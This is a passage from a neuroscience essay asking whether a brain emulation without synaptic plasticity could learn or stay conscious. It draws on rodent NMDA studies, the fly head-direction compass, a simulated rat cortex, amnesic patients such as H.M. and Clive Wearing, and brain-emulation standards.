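Many experiments on learning without plasticity in mammals target the NMDA receptor. This receptor opens fully only if the sending cell releases the transmitter glutamate while the receiving cell is already active. Calcium then enters the receiving cell and starts the changes that strengthen the synapse. The drug AP5 blocks the receptor, which prevents this lasting strengthening, called long-term potentiation, at most synapses in the hippocampus.

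In the 1980s, Richard Morris and his colleagues infused AP5 into the brains of rats and trained them in a water maze, a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. The rats had to use landmarks around the room to find the platform. *The 1980s*, a review of research on the drug, reports that rats given AP5 took much longer to learn the location over five days and spent much less time in the correct quarter of the pool when tested. But they could still learn to tell two visual stimuli apart. Morris (1989), in *Synaptic plasticity and learning*, reports five experiments in which rats given AP5 likewise had trouble learning places but could still learn visual differences.

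The effect also depended on when the rats received the drug. They needed working NMDA receptors to acquire a memory, but not to store it or recall it later. We would expect roughly the same of a frozen copy, which should remember where a platform was before the copying but be unable to learn a new location.

However, AP5 also blocks some of the ordinary signals between neurons. The drug spreads beyond the hippocampus, and in parts of the neocortex NMDA receptors carry a substantial share of these signals. A rat might therefore fail to learn because its cortex can't process what the rat sees. A simulation with fixed weights would still transmit these signals.

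Tsien, Huerta and Tonegawa (1996), in *The Essential Role of Hippocampal CA1 NMDA Receptor–Dependent Synaptic Plasticity in Spatial Memory*, avoided most of this problem by deleting a gene for the receptor in only one type of cell, the pyramidal cells of a hippocampal region called CA1. These cells are one of the hippocampus's main outputs. The deletion probably occurred in the third week after birth, about two weeks after CA1 had finished developing. Mice that lack the gene everywhere die soon after birth, but these mice grew up without obvious abnormalities.

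In slices of CA1 from the mutant mice, a given input produced a normal response, and two inputs in quick succession produced the usual brief facilitation, so this form of short-term plasticity was intact. But a one-second burst at 100 pulses per second had no lasting effect in the mutants, though it strengthened synapses in normal mice for at least 45 minutes. The table compares the mutants with three control groups: ordinary mice, mice with only the enzyme that cuts out the gene, and mice with only the markers where that enzyme cuts. To test memory, Tsien and colleagues trained the mice in the water maze for 12 days, then removed the platform and let each mouse swim for 60 seconds.

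| Mice | Synaptic response 45 minutes after the burst | Time in the trained quarter of the pool | Times the mouse crossed the platform's old position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants | 100% of baseline | about 15 seconds (chance) | 1.6 |
| Ordinary mice | 178% | 26.5 seconds | 4.2 |
| Enzyme only | 169% | 21.4 seconds | 4.0 |
| Markers only | 157% | 23.6 seconds | 2.8 |

During training, the mutants' average time to reach the platform fell from 50 seconds to 28, although they remained slower than the controls. When Tsien and colleagues removed the platform, the mutants showed no preference for the quarter where it had been. The times alone would have suggested a weak memory of the place. The mutants may have learned something simpler, such as how far the platform was from the wall. In another version of the task, with a black rectangle marking the platform, they learned a little slowly at first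 but ended up as good as the controls.

These mice are probably a better analogy for a frozen brain than rats given AP5, but most of their plasticity was intact. Synapses in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, still strengthened normally. Even in CA1, very fast bursts of stimulation strengthened synapses through a mechanism that doesn't use NMDA receptors, and the response was about 35% larger an hour later.

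It is also unclear exactly what the blocked receptors contribute to spatial learning. *Hippocampal NMDA receptors are important for behavioural inhibition but not for encoding associative spatial memories* cites experiments in which rats first learned a water maze without AP5 and then moved to a pool in a different laboratory. They learned the new location almost as well as untreated rats, even though they were given AP5 there. Practice on a non-spatial task did not protect other rats in the same way. So the receptors may be needed to learn how this kind of task works, or to hold back a wrong choice, more than to store a particular place. The mice in the study by Tsien and colleagues had no earlier practice in the pool, so their failure doesn't show which of these abilities they lacked.

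This objection weakens the inference that an animal can't learn places if its NMDA receptors are blocked. It doesn't support the claim that a frozen copy could learn a new room, because the practised rats still had every form of plasticity that doesn't depend on those receptors, while the copy would have none.

In *Object-in-Place Associative Recognition Memory Depends on Glutamate Receptor Neurotransmission Within Two Defined Hippocampal-Cortical Circuits*, researchers tested whether animals remembered which object had been in which place. They infused AP5, which blocks NMDA receptors, into the hippocampus on one side of the brain and the perirhinal cortex on the other, so that the two areas could not work together normally in either hemisphere. Animals given the drug before they explored the objects had normal memory after five minutes but impaired memory after an hour. The drug had no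 effect when given just before the test. Something other than NMDA-dependent plasticity must have held the memory for the first five minutes. If that was continuing activity, a frozen copy might pass the five-minute test, but if it was another kind of synaptic change, the copy would fail both tests.

### A compass that adjusts to its surroundings

Pairing odours with shocks and having animals find hidden platforms are obvious tests of learning. A fly also needs plasticity to keep track of the direction it is facing, which most people would call perception.

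Compass neurons in the fly's brain form a ring, and at any moment one part of the ring is active. This bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. Signals about the fly's own movement shift the bump even in the dark, but small errors build up, so the fly also uses what it sees. The visual signals come from ring neurons, which respond to objects in particular parts of the visual field and inhibit the compass neurons. Each ring neuron contacts every compass neuron. If all these synapses were equally strong, a ring neuron would inhibit the whole compass equally, and the fly would lose information about where the object was.

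In *Sensorimotor experience remaps visual input to a heading-direction network*, Fisher, Lu and colleagues (2019) recorded from individual compass neurons while a bright bar flashed at random positions around the fly. The bar inhibited almost every neuron at some positions but not at others. Which positions inhibited which neurons differed from fly to fly, so the pattern can't simply be a map that all flies inherit.

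To see how the compass could acquire such a map, let $v_j$ be the activity of ring neuron $j$ and $w_{ij}$ the strength with which it inhibits compass neuron $i$. The total visual inhibition of that compass neuron is

$$I_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j$$

Compass neurons compete with one another, and the bump tends to move to wherever $I_i$ is lowest. In the model from *Generation of stable heading representations in diverse visual scenes* (Kim, Hermundstad and colleagues, 2019), a synapse between a ring neuron and a compass neuron weakens when both are active and strengthens when only the compass neuron is active. As the fly turns, the compass neuron that is active when the sun is in a given position therefore becomes the one that the sun inhibits least from that position. Starting from random weights, the model developed a stable map.

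Kim and colleagues tested this idea in flies that were tethered but flying. They used light to create an artificial bump at a chosen place on the ring and showed the fly a scene at a fixed angle to it. Then they moved the bump and the scene together through eight positions. After five minutes of this, they let the fly control the scene by turning, and the bump kept its new relation to the scene. The relation didn't change if the fly lacked the light-sensitive protein or if the experimenters kept the arena dark. Some flies adopted the new relation all the way round the ring even when the bump had covered only part of it during the pairing (6 of 10 flies when it covered half the ring, and 7 of 20 when it covered a sixth).

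Fisher and colleagues changed the map without directly controlling any neurons. They put walking flies in a virtual world with one bright bar, added an identical bar on the opposite side for 20 minutes, and then removed it. With two bars, the view was the same after half a turn as after a full turn, and the bump jumped between two opposite positions on the ring. Once the second bar was gone, the old relation between bump and bar returned immediately in about half of the 19 flies. In the others, the bump kept switching for several minutes or settled into a new relation.

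They also measured the visual inhibition of single compass neurons before and after 12 minutes with two bars. In 4 of 22 neurons, the inhibition changed more than in any of the 17 neurons from flies that had seen only one bar. The change was larger in neurons whose activity had varied with the fly's heading during those 12 minutes, and there was little change in neurons whose activity had hardly varied. Seeing two bars was therefore not enough to change the inhibition, as we would expect if the synapse responds to activity on both sides.

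Both groups concluded that this change most likely happens at the synapses between ring neurons and compass neurons. *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* presents evidence that the ring neuron's side of the synapse detects when the two cells are active together, which would require a signal to travel backwards from the compass neuron. The paper also gives an instructive role to octopamine, one of the fly's neuromodulators, so a simulation may need to include more than the two neurons' firing to reproduce the change. Larval zebrafish have a similar compass, and Tanaka and Portugues report that the match between landmarks and compass neurons also differs between individual fish and depends on experience.

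### A frozen compass in a new scene

None of these experiments blocked plasticity in a fly's compass and then moved the fly to new surroundings, but we can use the model to roughly predict what would happen. In the dark, blocking plasticity should make no difference at first, because the bump of activity follows the fly's own movements. A single bright cue like the one the fly already knew should also cause no trouble, because the fly could still use its old map to track how far it had turned, and it doesn't matter which compass neuron represents north.

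Two landmarks are harder. Imagine a compass with only four neurons, for north, east, south and west, in a fly that has lived with the sun in the north. When the fly faces north, the sun is ahead, so the synapse from "something ahead" to the north neuron has weakened to 0.2. When it faces west, the sun is on the right, so the synapse from "something on the right" to the west neuron has also weakened to 0.2, and so on around the ring. All other synapses have a strength of 1.

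Now the fly enters a scene with an equally bright landmark in the east. If it faces north, the sun is ahead and the landmark is on the right. We can add up the inhibition for a frozen compass and for a plastic one that has already looked around and kept its bump in line with the sun:

| Compass neuron | Inhibition, frozen | Inhibition, plastic |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| East | 2.0 | 1.2 |
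| South | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| West | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the frozen compass, north and west are equally good places for the bump. This compass responds to the landmark on the right as it would to the sun on the right, which used to mean that the fly was facing west. The plastic compass has learned to associate the landmark on the right with facing north, so north is clearly the better place for the bump.

The frozen fly wouldn't necessarily get lost. Its sense of its own movement could hold the bump at north for a while, and the two possible positions would turn together as the fly turned. But if a cloud covered the sun or the fly turned suddenly, the bump could jump by 90 degrees. According to *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, a review of such circuits, the bumps of real flies may follow a scene only partly, jump or become unstable when vision conflicts with self-motion. Real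 ring neurons also respond to the height of objects, which would sometimes help the frozen compass tell a landmark from the sun.

A frozen copy's behavior could depend heavily on when the copy was made. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the compass backwards, so that what the fly saw drove the bump in the wrong direction as the fly turned. Their model corrected this after enough turning, but the experiments on flies were too short to show whether a real compass does the same. A copy frozen just after the training would keep the reversed visual map permanently. Freezing a copy before the two-bar experiment would instead help it, because it would use its old map as soon as the second bar disappeared, while about half of the real flies did not.

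Plasticity could also repair mistakes in the copy. If a scan recorded the strengths of these synapses inaccurately, a simulation with plasticity might rebuild a usable map in a few minutes of turning, as the model did from random weights. A frozen simulation would keep the errors. We don't know how much of the map a scan would capture. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs suitable for flexible navigation and context-dependent action selection* looked for traces of the map in the number of synapses between ring neurons and compass neurons, but notes that experience could change the strength of a connection in many other ways.

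A modeller could try to avoid the problem by leaving out the variable map. *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* describes a model without one, and suggests that the visual system might send the compass only a signal of how fast the scene is moving. The bump should then start at a random position in each trial, which doesn't fully agree with what experimenters see in flies.

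### One simulated cortex before and after plasticity

Researchers can switch off plasticity in a simulation without affecting anything else, which they can't do in an animal. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland built a detailed model of the part of a young rat's cortex that processes touch. Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues (2025) added long-term plasticity to 211,712 of the model's neurons in *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity*.

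The simulation used a rule from Chindemi, Abdellah and colleagues (2022), in *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression in the neocortex*. It tracks the calcium in each synapse between excitatory neurons. The synapse weakens if its calcium rises above one threshold and strengthens if it rises above a second, higher one. The network received one of ten input patterns every half second, in random order, for ten minutes of simulated time.

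Only about 7% of the synapses changed, around 15 million. About 5% weakened and 2% strengthened, but those that strengthened tended to change more. Most of the change happened in the first one to two minutes. Synapses between neurons that often fired together were up to about three times as likely to change as the average synapse. When Ecker and colleagues replaced the input patterns with random spikes at the same average rate, 25% fewer connections changed, so the pattern of the input mattered as well as its average rate.

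To find out what the changes did, they turned long-term plasticity off again and compared the network's activity with its original and final weights. The average firing rate was slightly lower with the final weights, and the correlations between neurons were about the same. But one group of neurons that had responded to two patterns had split into two groups, one for each pattern. The sequence of groups that responded to a given pattern also became more consistent for most patterns, even though single neurons became slightly less reliable.

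The network with its original weights is a frozen copy of the network as it was ten minutes earlier. It would match the later network well on the usual summary statistics, so someone who checked only firing rates and correlations could easily miss that the later network had become better at telling two patterns apart. An earlier study by the same group, *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* (2024), had already found that groups of neurons in the model respond to each stimulus in a characteristic order before anyone added long-term plasticity, so the frozen copy's responses weren't random.

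Plasticity also helped to stabilise the network. When Ecker and colleagues raised the calcium level outside the cells, synapses released transmitter more readily and the whole network fired in synchronised bursts. With plasticity on, the weights fell and the bursts stopped within about a minute. The bursts would probably have continued if the weights had been fixed. Few people would call this function learning either, and losing it could do more harm than forgetting a pattern.

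The result also qualifies the warning by Zenke and Gerstner that Hebbian rules need a fast correction to prevent runaway activity. Ecker and colleagues added no such correction, and their network stayed stable for ten minutes. They credit the calcium-based rule, low firing rates and realistic wiring. We don't know whether the network would stay stable for days. The model also leaves out neuromodulators, new synapses and plasticity in inhibitory connections, and it has no body or task. We can't say from this comparison how much worse an animal would behave with its plasticity frozen.

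In models of the mushroom body built from a connectome, plasticity is useful only if the activity it works on is realistic. Suppose that each of two odours activates a random 10% of the Kenyon cells, which is a realistic share. If training weakens the synapses of every cell that responds to the first odour, it will also weaken about 10% of the synapses that the second odour uses, and the fly can still tell the two apart. But in the first version of the model by Minnick and colleagues, different odours activated nearly the same cells, so training it to avoid one odour would have taught it to avoid the other. Minnick and colleagues then reduced the overlap.

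### How soon a frozen copy should differ

The table roughly estimates how long a frozen copy should take to behave differently from the animal, assuming the copy starts with the right weights. The times run from when the animal has the relevant experience, so a copy that never receives a shock could match a fly's responses to odours for much longer than the table suggests. Most of the times are upper limits, because the change may have happened before experimenters first looked for it.

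| Behaviour | Relevant experience | When a frozen copy should begin to differ |
|---|---|---|
| First response to an odour, taste or touch | None | Little difference, except where short-term plasticity matters within the first second |
| Keeping direction under a familiar single cue | None | Probably not within minutes |
| Responses of simulated cortex to repeated patterns | Ten patterns in random order | Weights differ within 1–2 minutes; Ecker and colleagues compared the responses after 10 |
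| Avoiding a constant odour | Continuous exposure | After more than a minute, when a normal fly begins to habituate |
| Avoiding an odour paired with shocks | One minute of odour with 12 shocks | By 30–60 minutes after training, and probably much sooner |
| Keeping direction after the scene changes | Turning in the new scene | Within about 5 minutes in some flies, and 12–20 minutes in others |
| Remembering which object was where | Exploring the objects | Between 5 minutes and an hour if activity holds the early memory, otherwise sooner |
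| Finding a hidden platform | Four swims a day | After the first day and by the sixth |

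## People who cannot form new memories

Brain damage has left some people able to hold a conversation but unable to remember it afterwards. Unlike flies, rats and mice, they can tell us what life is like after losing much of the ability to learn.

The best known is Henry Molaison, an American whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008. He had severe epilepsy that drugs did not control. In 1953, when he was 27, the neurosurgeon William Scoville removed part of the inner side of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that the removal reached about 8 centimetres back from the tips of the lobes.

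The operation made Molaison's seizures milder and less frequent, but he could no longer form new declarative memories, the conscious memories of facts and events. *Patient HM* (Grose-Fifer, 2024) reports that he could forget what he had eaten for lunch minutes after finishing it. He also lost some memories from before the operation. *The Hippocampus, Memory, and Consciousness* (Postle, 2009) cites an estimate that this loss reached back 11 years.

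### What Molaison kept

Molaison's IQ was above average, his perception was normal, and he could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *The Nature of Amnesia*. Researchers long described his language as normal too, though *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* argues that it was not. Even so, he could follow a question and answer it sensibly.

Postle describes a long drive on which Molaison and two researchers each chose a colour and counted the oncoming cars that matched it. Molaison chose white, joined in a debate about whether a teal car was blue or green, and won by reaching 20 first. A few minutes later, one of the researchers asked what he was thinking about, and he replied that his count had reached 36. The conversation then turned to other topics. When the driver asked about the game soon afterwards, Molaison could not remember playing it, even after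 the driver listed the three colours.

He seemed to enjoy the company and smiled when he won. In one interview he also worried, "have I done or said anything amiss?", and compared his condition to waking from a dream. These are signs of enjoyment and anxiety, not physical pain, but they suggest that things could still go well or badly for him from his own point of view.

In an experiment that Postle summarises, Molaison could reproduce intervals of up to 20 seconds normally but greatly misjudged longer ones. The experimenter extrapolated that an hour felt to Molaison like three minutes, and a year like three hours. We shouldn't take the estimate for a year literally, because it goes far beyond the intervals anyone could test.

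### Learning without remembering

Molaison could still learn some things. In one task, he traced a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, which is difficult at first because the reflection reverses some movements. He made fewer errors over three days of practice, although he did not remember doing the task before. Grose-Fifer reports evidence that he kept the skill for up to a year.

Molaison also showed priming, in which an earlier experience affects a response without the person remembering it. Five minutes after he studied some words, they influenced how he completed three-letter word beginnings and how well he identified briefly flashed words. He seemed unaware that he had studied anything. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) reports that he could even learn very simple mazes, but only extremely slowly and only if the sequence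 of turns was short enough to hold in mind at once.

For decades it was less clear whether he could learn new facts. In *Evidence for Semantic Learning in Profound Amnesia*, O'Kane, Kensinger and Corkin (2004) tested what he knew about people who had become famous since his operation. He was a good subject because he probably had no working hippocampus. Scans showed that Scoville had removed its front half and the entorhinal cortex, which provides most of the sensory input to the hippocampus, and that the remaining 2 centimetres had shrunk.

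In the first task, the researchers read out 70 first names in 2002 and asked Molaison, who was 76, for the first surname that came to mind. Half the names could be completed with the surname of someone famous before his operation, and half with the surname of someone famous after it. The next day they repeated the names with clues, such as a short description of Picasso before "Pablo". In another task, Molaison and 11 people of similar age and education had to pick the famous name from each of 76 pairs and then explain why the person was famous. The other name in each pair came from a telephone book.

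| Measure | Famous before the operation: Molaison | Famous before: controls | Famous after the operation: Molaison | Famous after: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous surname given, first name only | 51% | not tested | 34% | not tested |
| Famous surname given, with clues | 94% | not tested | 66% | not tested |
| Famous name picked from a pair | 92% | 94% | 88% | 94% |
| Facts given per person recognised | 1.35 | 1.49 | 0.76 | 1.54 |

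The clues helped Molaison about as much with the newer names as with the older ones. O'Kane and colleagues take this as evidence that he had linked the new names to facts about the people. But on the first day he could name anyone, including childhood friends, while on the second he knew the answer was someone famous. This change of instructions could explain some of the improvement.

The facts he gave are better evidence. He could give uniquely identifying facts about 12 of the people in the "after" group. He called the astronaut John Glenn "the first rocketeer" and said that Lee Harvey Oswald had assassinated the president. The 12 cases aren't equally convincing, because the researchers counted Gandhi as someone who became famous after the operation, although he was world-famous before he died in 1948. But Molaison can't have known about Glenn's flight or Kennedy's assassination before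 his operation in 1953.

His learning was patchy. He described Yoko Ono as "an important man in Japan", and on earlier occasions he had said that Kennedy was still alive. He also knew more about people who became famous in the 1960s than about those who became famous in the 1980s, while healthy people usually know more about recent celebrities. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that he learned facts only through many repetitions, and that he had heard the older names more often. They think this slow learning relied on parts of the temporal lobe that Scoville had left in place.

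Another patient, E.P., had more extensive damage and learned in a different way. Bayley and Squire reported in 2002 that they taught him three-word sentences in 24 sessions over 12 weeks. By the end, he could supply a sentence's missing word 18.8% of the time and choose the correct answer from two options 64.6% of the time. But he did not show this learning when the researchers replaced a word in the sentence with a synonym, and he was no more confident when he was right than when he was wrong. So new information can sometimes affect what a person says without becoming a conscious memory.

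### Waking up for the first time

Clive Wearing was a British conductor and keyboard player when herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, left him with severe amnesia. In a filmed conversation that Postle transcribes, he and his wife are sitting in a park. She asks whether he knows how they got there, and he says no. When she tells him they have been there for at least ten minutes, he replies that he has no knowledge of it and that his eyes have only just started working. He becomes agitated and demands to know what has been going on.

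Wearing also kept a diary. At 10:49 one morning he wrote that he was totally awake for the first time, and at 11:05, directly underneath, that he was perfectly awake for the first time. He filled whole pages with similar entries, written 5 to 45 minutes apart.

The entry at 11:05 was wrong, since he had evidently been awake to write the one above it. The gaps recorded in his diary were in his memory rather than his consciousness. If a frozen copy of a brain kept saying that it had just woken up, we would likewise learn little about whether it had been conscious a minute earlier.

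Severe amnesia does not always cause this kind of distress. Patient K.C. lost nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides, along with other tissue, in a motorcycle accident in 1981. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as polite, cooperative and friendly, with intact language, visual perception and working memory, though more reserved than before the accident.

### A damaged brain and a frozen one

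These people could converse, perceive, make choices, enjoy themselves and become upset, and by every outward sign they were conscious. Their cases are an obvious problem for any theory that says consciousness requires forming new declarative memories. Their amnesia is also no reason to think that their interests matter less.

Molaison's knowledge of Glenn and Oswald is evidence that his brain could still change, so he is a poor example of a conscious brain that can't. He learned about events of the 1960s and could still describe them in 2002, and a pattern of firing could hardly have lasted that long. Something in his brain must have changed and stayed changed, most likely synapses in the areas that the surgery had spared. His mirror drawing also shows changes that lasted for days or months, and his priming shows changes that lasted for minutes.

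A frozen copy of a healthy brain would have a complete hippocampus, so it should keep memories from the years just before the copying, whereas Molaison lost memories from the years just before his surgery. It might also do better at tasks that need the hippocampus from moment to moment. Postle reports that people with hippocampal damage imagine new scenes in less detail than other people do, and that some have trouble remembering where objects were on a screen after only one second. But unlike Molaison, a frozen copy should not get better at mirror drawing with practice, unless ongoing activity could hold some of the skill.

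The amnesia cases are therefore good evidence that a person can be conscious without forming new declarative memories. They are much weaker evidence about a brain in which no synapse changes, because synapses in most of Molaison's brain could still change during every conversation with him.

### Holding a number in mind

Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds, is a harder case. Molaison's was largely intact, so he could keep counting cars. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* describes similar results in other patients with damage to the same area, who recalled short sequences of words normally after delays of up to 12 seconds. These results show that working memory can survive without much of the hippocampus, but not whether it can survive without any changes in synapses.

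On one view, a group of neurons holds an item by continuing to fire after the stimulus has gone, like the loop that learned about odours and shocks with fixed weights. Earlier long-term plasticity may have built the connections within the group, but those connections don't need to change while the group holds the item.

Recordings from the prefrontal cortex support this view. In a typical task, an animal sees a stimulus, waits a few seconds and then responds to it. According to *Simulations of working memory spiking networks driven by short-term plasticity*, some neurons fire selectively for the stimulus throughout the delay, and if something interrupts their firing, the animal gets the task wrong. In *Mechanisms of distributed working memory in a large-scale network of macaque neocortex*, a simulation of many connected areas could hold an item through firing alone, though a single isolated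 area could not.

In 2008, Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed instead that short-term changes in synapses can hold an item in memory after neurons stop firing. While a group of neurons fires, calcium builds up in their terminals and briefly strengthens the synapses between them. The neurons can then fall silent. When a signal later reaches every group, only the group with strengthened synapses responds strongly. This response retrieves the item and strengthens the synapses again.

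We can see how this works with the release fraction $p$ from Hennig's model of a synapse, the share of available vesicles that each spike releases. Let its resting value be $p_0$, and suppose that a burst of firing raises it to $p_1$. With a time constant $\tau_f$, its value at time $t$ after the burst is

$$p(t) = p_0 + (p_1 - p_0)\,e^{-t/\tau_f}$$

If $p_0 = 0.2$, $p_1 = 0.8$, $\tau_f$ = 1.5 seconds and the vesicles have been replaced, then $p$ is 0.51 after one second, so a spike has about 2.5 times its resting effect. The effect falls to 1.4 times its resting level after three seconds and 1.1 times after five, so the group would need to fire again every few seconds to keep the item. Facilitation that faded within tens of milliseconds, as it does at many synapses, would be too brief to keep the item this way.

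Some evidence also supports this view. *A functional spiking-neuron model of activity-silent working memory in humans* cites recordings in which firing during the delay was intermittent or absent. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* reports that people could recall a target's position better than chance without sustained brain activity, and models this with short-term synaptic changes. A recording can miss neurons that are still firing, though, so apparent silence does not prove that synapses held the item.

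*Holding Information in Mind May Mean Storing It Among Synapses*, from Neuroscience News, describes a study in which a group at MIT trained artificial networks on the same working memory task as real animals. Networks with and without short-term plasticity could hold the information, but only those with it produced activity like that in real brains. This suggests that animals use short-term plasticity for working memory, but that a network built without it can do the task.

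Both views may be partly right. Firing might hold whatever a person is attending to, while synapses hold the rest. Firing might also renew a synaptic trace, in which case interrupting it would cause errors on either view.

### Counting cars with frozen synapses

Two simulated copies of a healthy person could play the car game. One would have short-term but not long-term plasticity, and the other would have neither, like Shiu and colleagues' fly model. Each would have to hold its count from one white car to the next.

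| What holds the count | Copy without long-term plasticity | Copy without either kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained firing | Keeps the count while the firing continues | Keeps it too, if the fixed synapses can sustain the firing |
| Short-term synaptic change | Keeps it for seconds, or longer if firing renews the change | Loses it when the firing stops |

A copy without long-term plasticity should therefore be able to play on either view. However, some models of working memory use a different kind of synaptic change. In *A Computational Model of Working Memory Based on Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, a simulated network stored a colour by changing its synapses according to the timing of spikes, and could recall it after a period without sustained firing. Bi and Poo found that changes of this kind lasted for at least 20 minutes, so a modeller might remove them along with the rest of long-term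 plasticity. If the brain relies on these changes for working memory, the copy could lose its count.

The copy with neither kind of plasticity may fail to hold an item even by sustained firing, because a brain's connections work together with its short-term plasticity. Barak and Tsodyks (2007), in *Persistent Activity in Neural Networks with Dynamic Synapses*, found that different mixtures of short-term strengthening and weakening produce qualitatively different behaviour in networks that hold items by firing. Suppose each spike in a group leads to 0.4 more spikes when the synapses are rested and one more when they are facilitated. If the modeller fixes the synapses at their rested strength, 100 spikes lead to 40, then 16, then about 6, and the item is soon lost. If the modeller fixes them at the facilitated strength, the firing can continue, but so can a stray burst unrelated to the count.

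The copy might also hold fewer items in short-term memory. In *Holding Multiple Items in Short Term Memory*, Rolls, Dempere-Marco and Deco (2013) simulated a network that could hold nine items at once with synaptic facilitation but many fewer without it. *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory*, a later paper by Mongillo and Tsodyks, proposes that a slower form of short-term synaptic strengthening stores when each item arrived. If so, disrupting this process should impair memory for the order and timing of items but not for the items themselves. The theory does not rest on specific neural recordings, so this is still only a prediction.

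The copy might manage to count cars despite these losses, because a count is a single number. Conversation would probably be harder, because the meaning of a sentence can depend on several words and their order. A copy with no plasticity at all might recognise every word of a question but be unable to answer it.

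## Published standards and expert surveys

A copied brain without long-term plasticity might keep count of passing cars but later forget having done so. Published standards differ on whether an emulation has to learn, so researchers could call this copy an emulation under some standards but not others.

The most detailed standard comes from Zanichelli and colleagues. They rate a model's biological realism on seven scales, including plasticity, and its observable behaviour on four, including the "learning horizon", or how long a period its learning covers. Both of these scales have four steps:

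| Step | Plasticity | Learning horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Completely static wiring and synapses | No learning |
| Second | Limited, such as short-term plasticity | Seconds |
| Third | More extensive, such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity | Days |
| Highest | Full dynamic plasticity, including growth and pruning of connections | Years |

A model can rank high on one scale and low on the other. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues is at the bottom of both. A network designed by Cotter and Conwell's method also has static synapses, but it can learn for as long as its activity lasts. The simulated rat cortex of Ecker and colleagues reaches the third step for plasticity but has no body or task, and therefore no learned behaviour to rate. The learning scale also jumps from seconds to days, although much of the learning in the fly experiments took minutes.

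### An emulation that cannot learn

The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must include to count as an emulation. The requirements do not mention plasticity. The model must cover approximately all the brain's neurons, follow an accurate connectome, include different cell types, represent each neuron at least as a point neuron (a single unit without branches), and run at the timescale of spikes.

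The report's own table is harder to interpret. It puts the label "Minimal brain emulation" beside its most detailed row, which includes full plasticity. But that row also requires multi-compartment neurons and microsecond resolution, so it can't be the same minimum as the website's. The website's list is probably the intended one, because the table's caption describes the minimum as a selection of requirements.

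Other publications from the same project set stricter standards. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) includes "how connections change over time" in its description of what emulations replicate. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, counts complete growth and pruning of connections among the minimum requirements for a "biologically faithful" emulation.

On the website's list, the Shiu model already comes close to being an emulation. It follows a connectome, uses point neurons and runs at the timescale of spikes. It has 127,400 of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, or 91%, which is enough for the report's definition of a whole brain (90%) but not for the website's (95%). It probably fails on cell types, because its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit. A modeller could add the missing neurons and give each cell type its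 own properties, and the result would qualify as a minimal brain emulation without being able to learn anything. (Shiu is one of the report's five authors, and the website discloses that he holds equity in Eon.)

This is consistent, because an emulation only has to reproduce the brain's causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, and a modeller can choose a level that leaves out changes in synapses. But we can't infer much from the word "emulation" about what the model will do after its first new experience. If the scan captured the right synaptic weights, a static emulation of the diary writer might describe a childhood event that the diary never mentions, but be unable to say an hour later what the interviewer had asked.

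Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, or how well a model's predictions match a biological reference, as a separate question, and meeting the minimum does not guarantee a good score. Whether missing plasticity lowers the score depends on the tests. A static model could score very well if they cover only first responses to tastes and touches. The report calls for tests of embodied behaviour and of responses to controlled interventions, but an experimenter could run both without training the model.

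In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose measuring fidelity with standardized tests of a wide range of skills, comparing the emulation with the original individual or with a typical brain. They expect people and companies to make different trade-offs between fidelity and cost, and they want ethical standards to recommend a minimum set of tests. That minimum would matter a great deal for plasticity, because a company could save money by leaving plasticity out, and tests of vocabulary and reflexes might not detect the omission.

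### What would count as an upload

Eon's announcement of an uploaded fly prompted several people to say what a real upload would need. The Carboncopies Foundation, in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), argues that success at a task is the wrong measure, because a trained body model can hide a brain model's failures. The foundation would score an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as a living fly's, both during a task and at rest. It says that researchers have not yet agreed on a full list of criteria, but it asks three questions of any digital fly:

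- Does its internal compass have the same dynamics as a real fly's?
- Does it move between internal states as a real fly does?
- Does it carry the memories or synaptic weights of a particular individual?

None of these questions explicitly requires learning. A frozen copy with accurate weights would pass the third, because it would have the individual's old memories. The first is harder, because a real fly's compass adjusts its synapses to new surroundings. A frozen compass might pass in a familiar scene and fail after a few minutes in a new one, so the result depends on how long the test lasts and where it takes place.

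The critical essay that compared Eon's system to a three-rule program sets a stricter standard. An uploaded fly should be able to do everything the original could, and it should run indefinitely, responding to new situations as the original would have. This standard implicitly requires learning, because flies learn, and a copy that didn't would soon respond differently. Andregg, Eon's chief executive, has replied that uploading comes in levels. The essay counters that the Shiu model would then have been a partial upload before Eon did anything with it.

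A graded scale seems reasonable to me for describing progress, but only if each level specifies whether the system can learn. Otherwise "partial upload" could refer to a simulated fly that is missing a few neurons or to one that can't form new memories.

Brinz's account in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* concerns physical duplicates, which he distinguishes from simulations using the example of a forest fire. A program can simulate the fire by tracking which squares of a grid are burning. Students could also put candles on a chessboard and light or remove them by hand according to the program's rules. The candles really burn, but the students spread the fire. If they replace the candles with closely spaced matches, heat spreads the fire between them, and the board duplicates a forest fire relative to that model.

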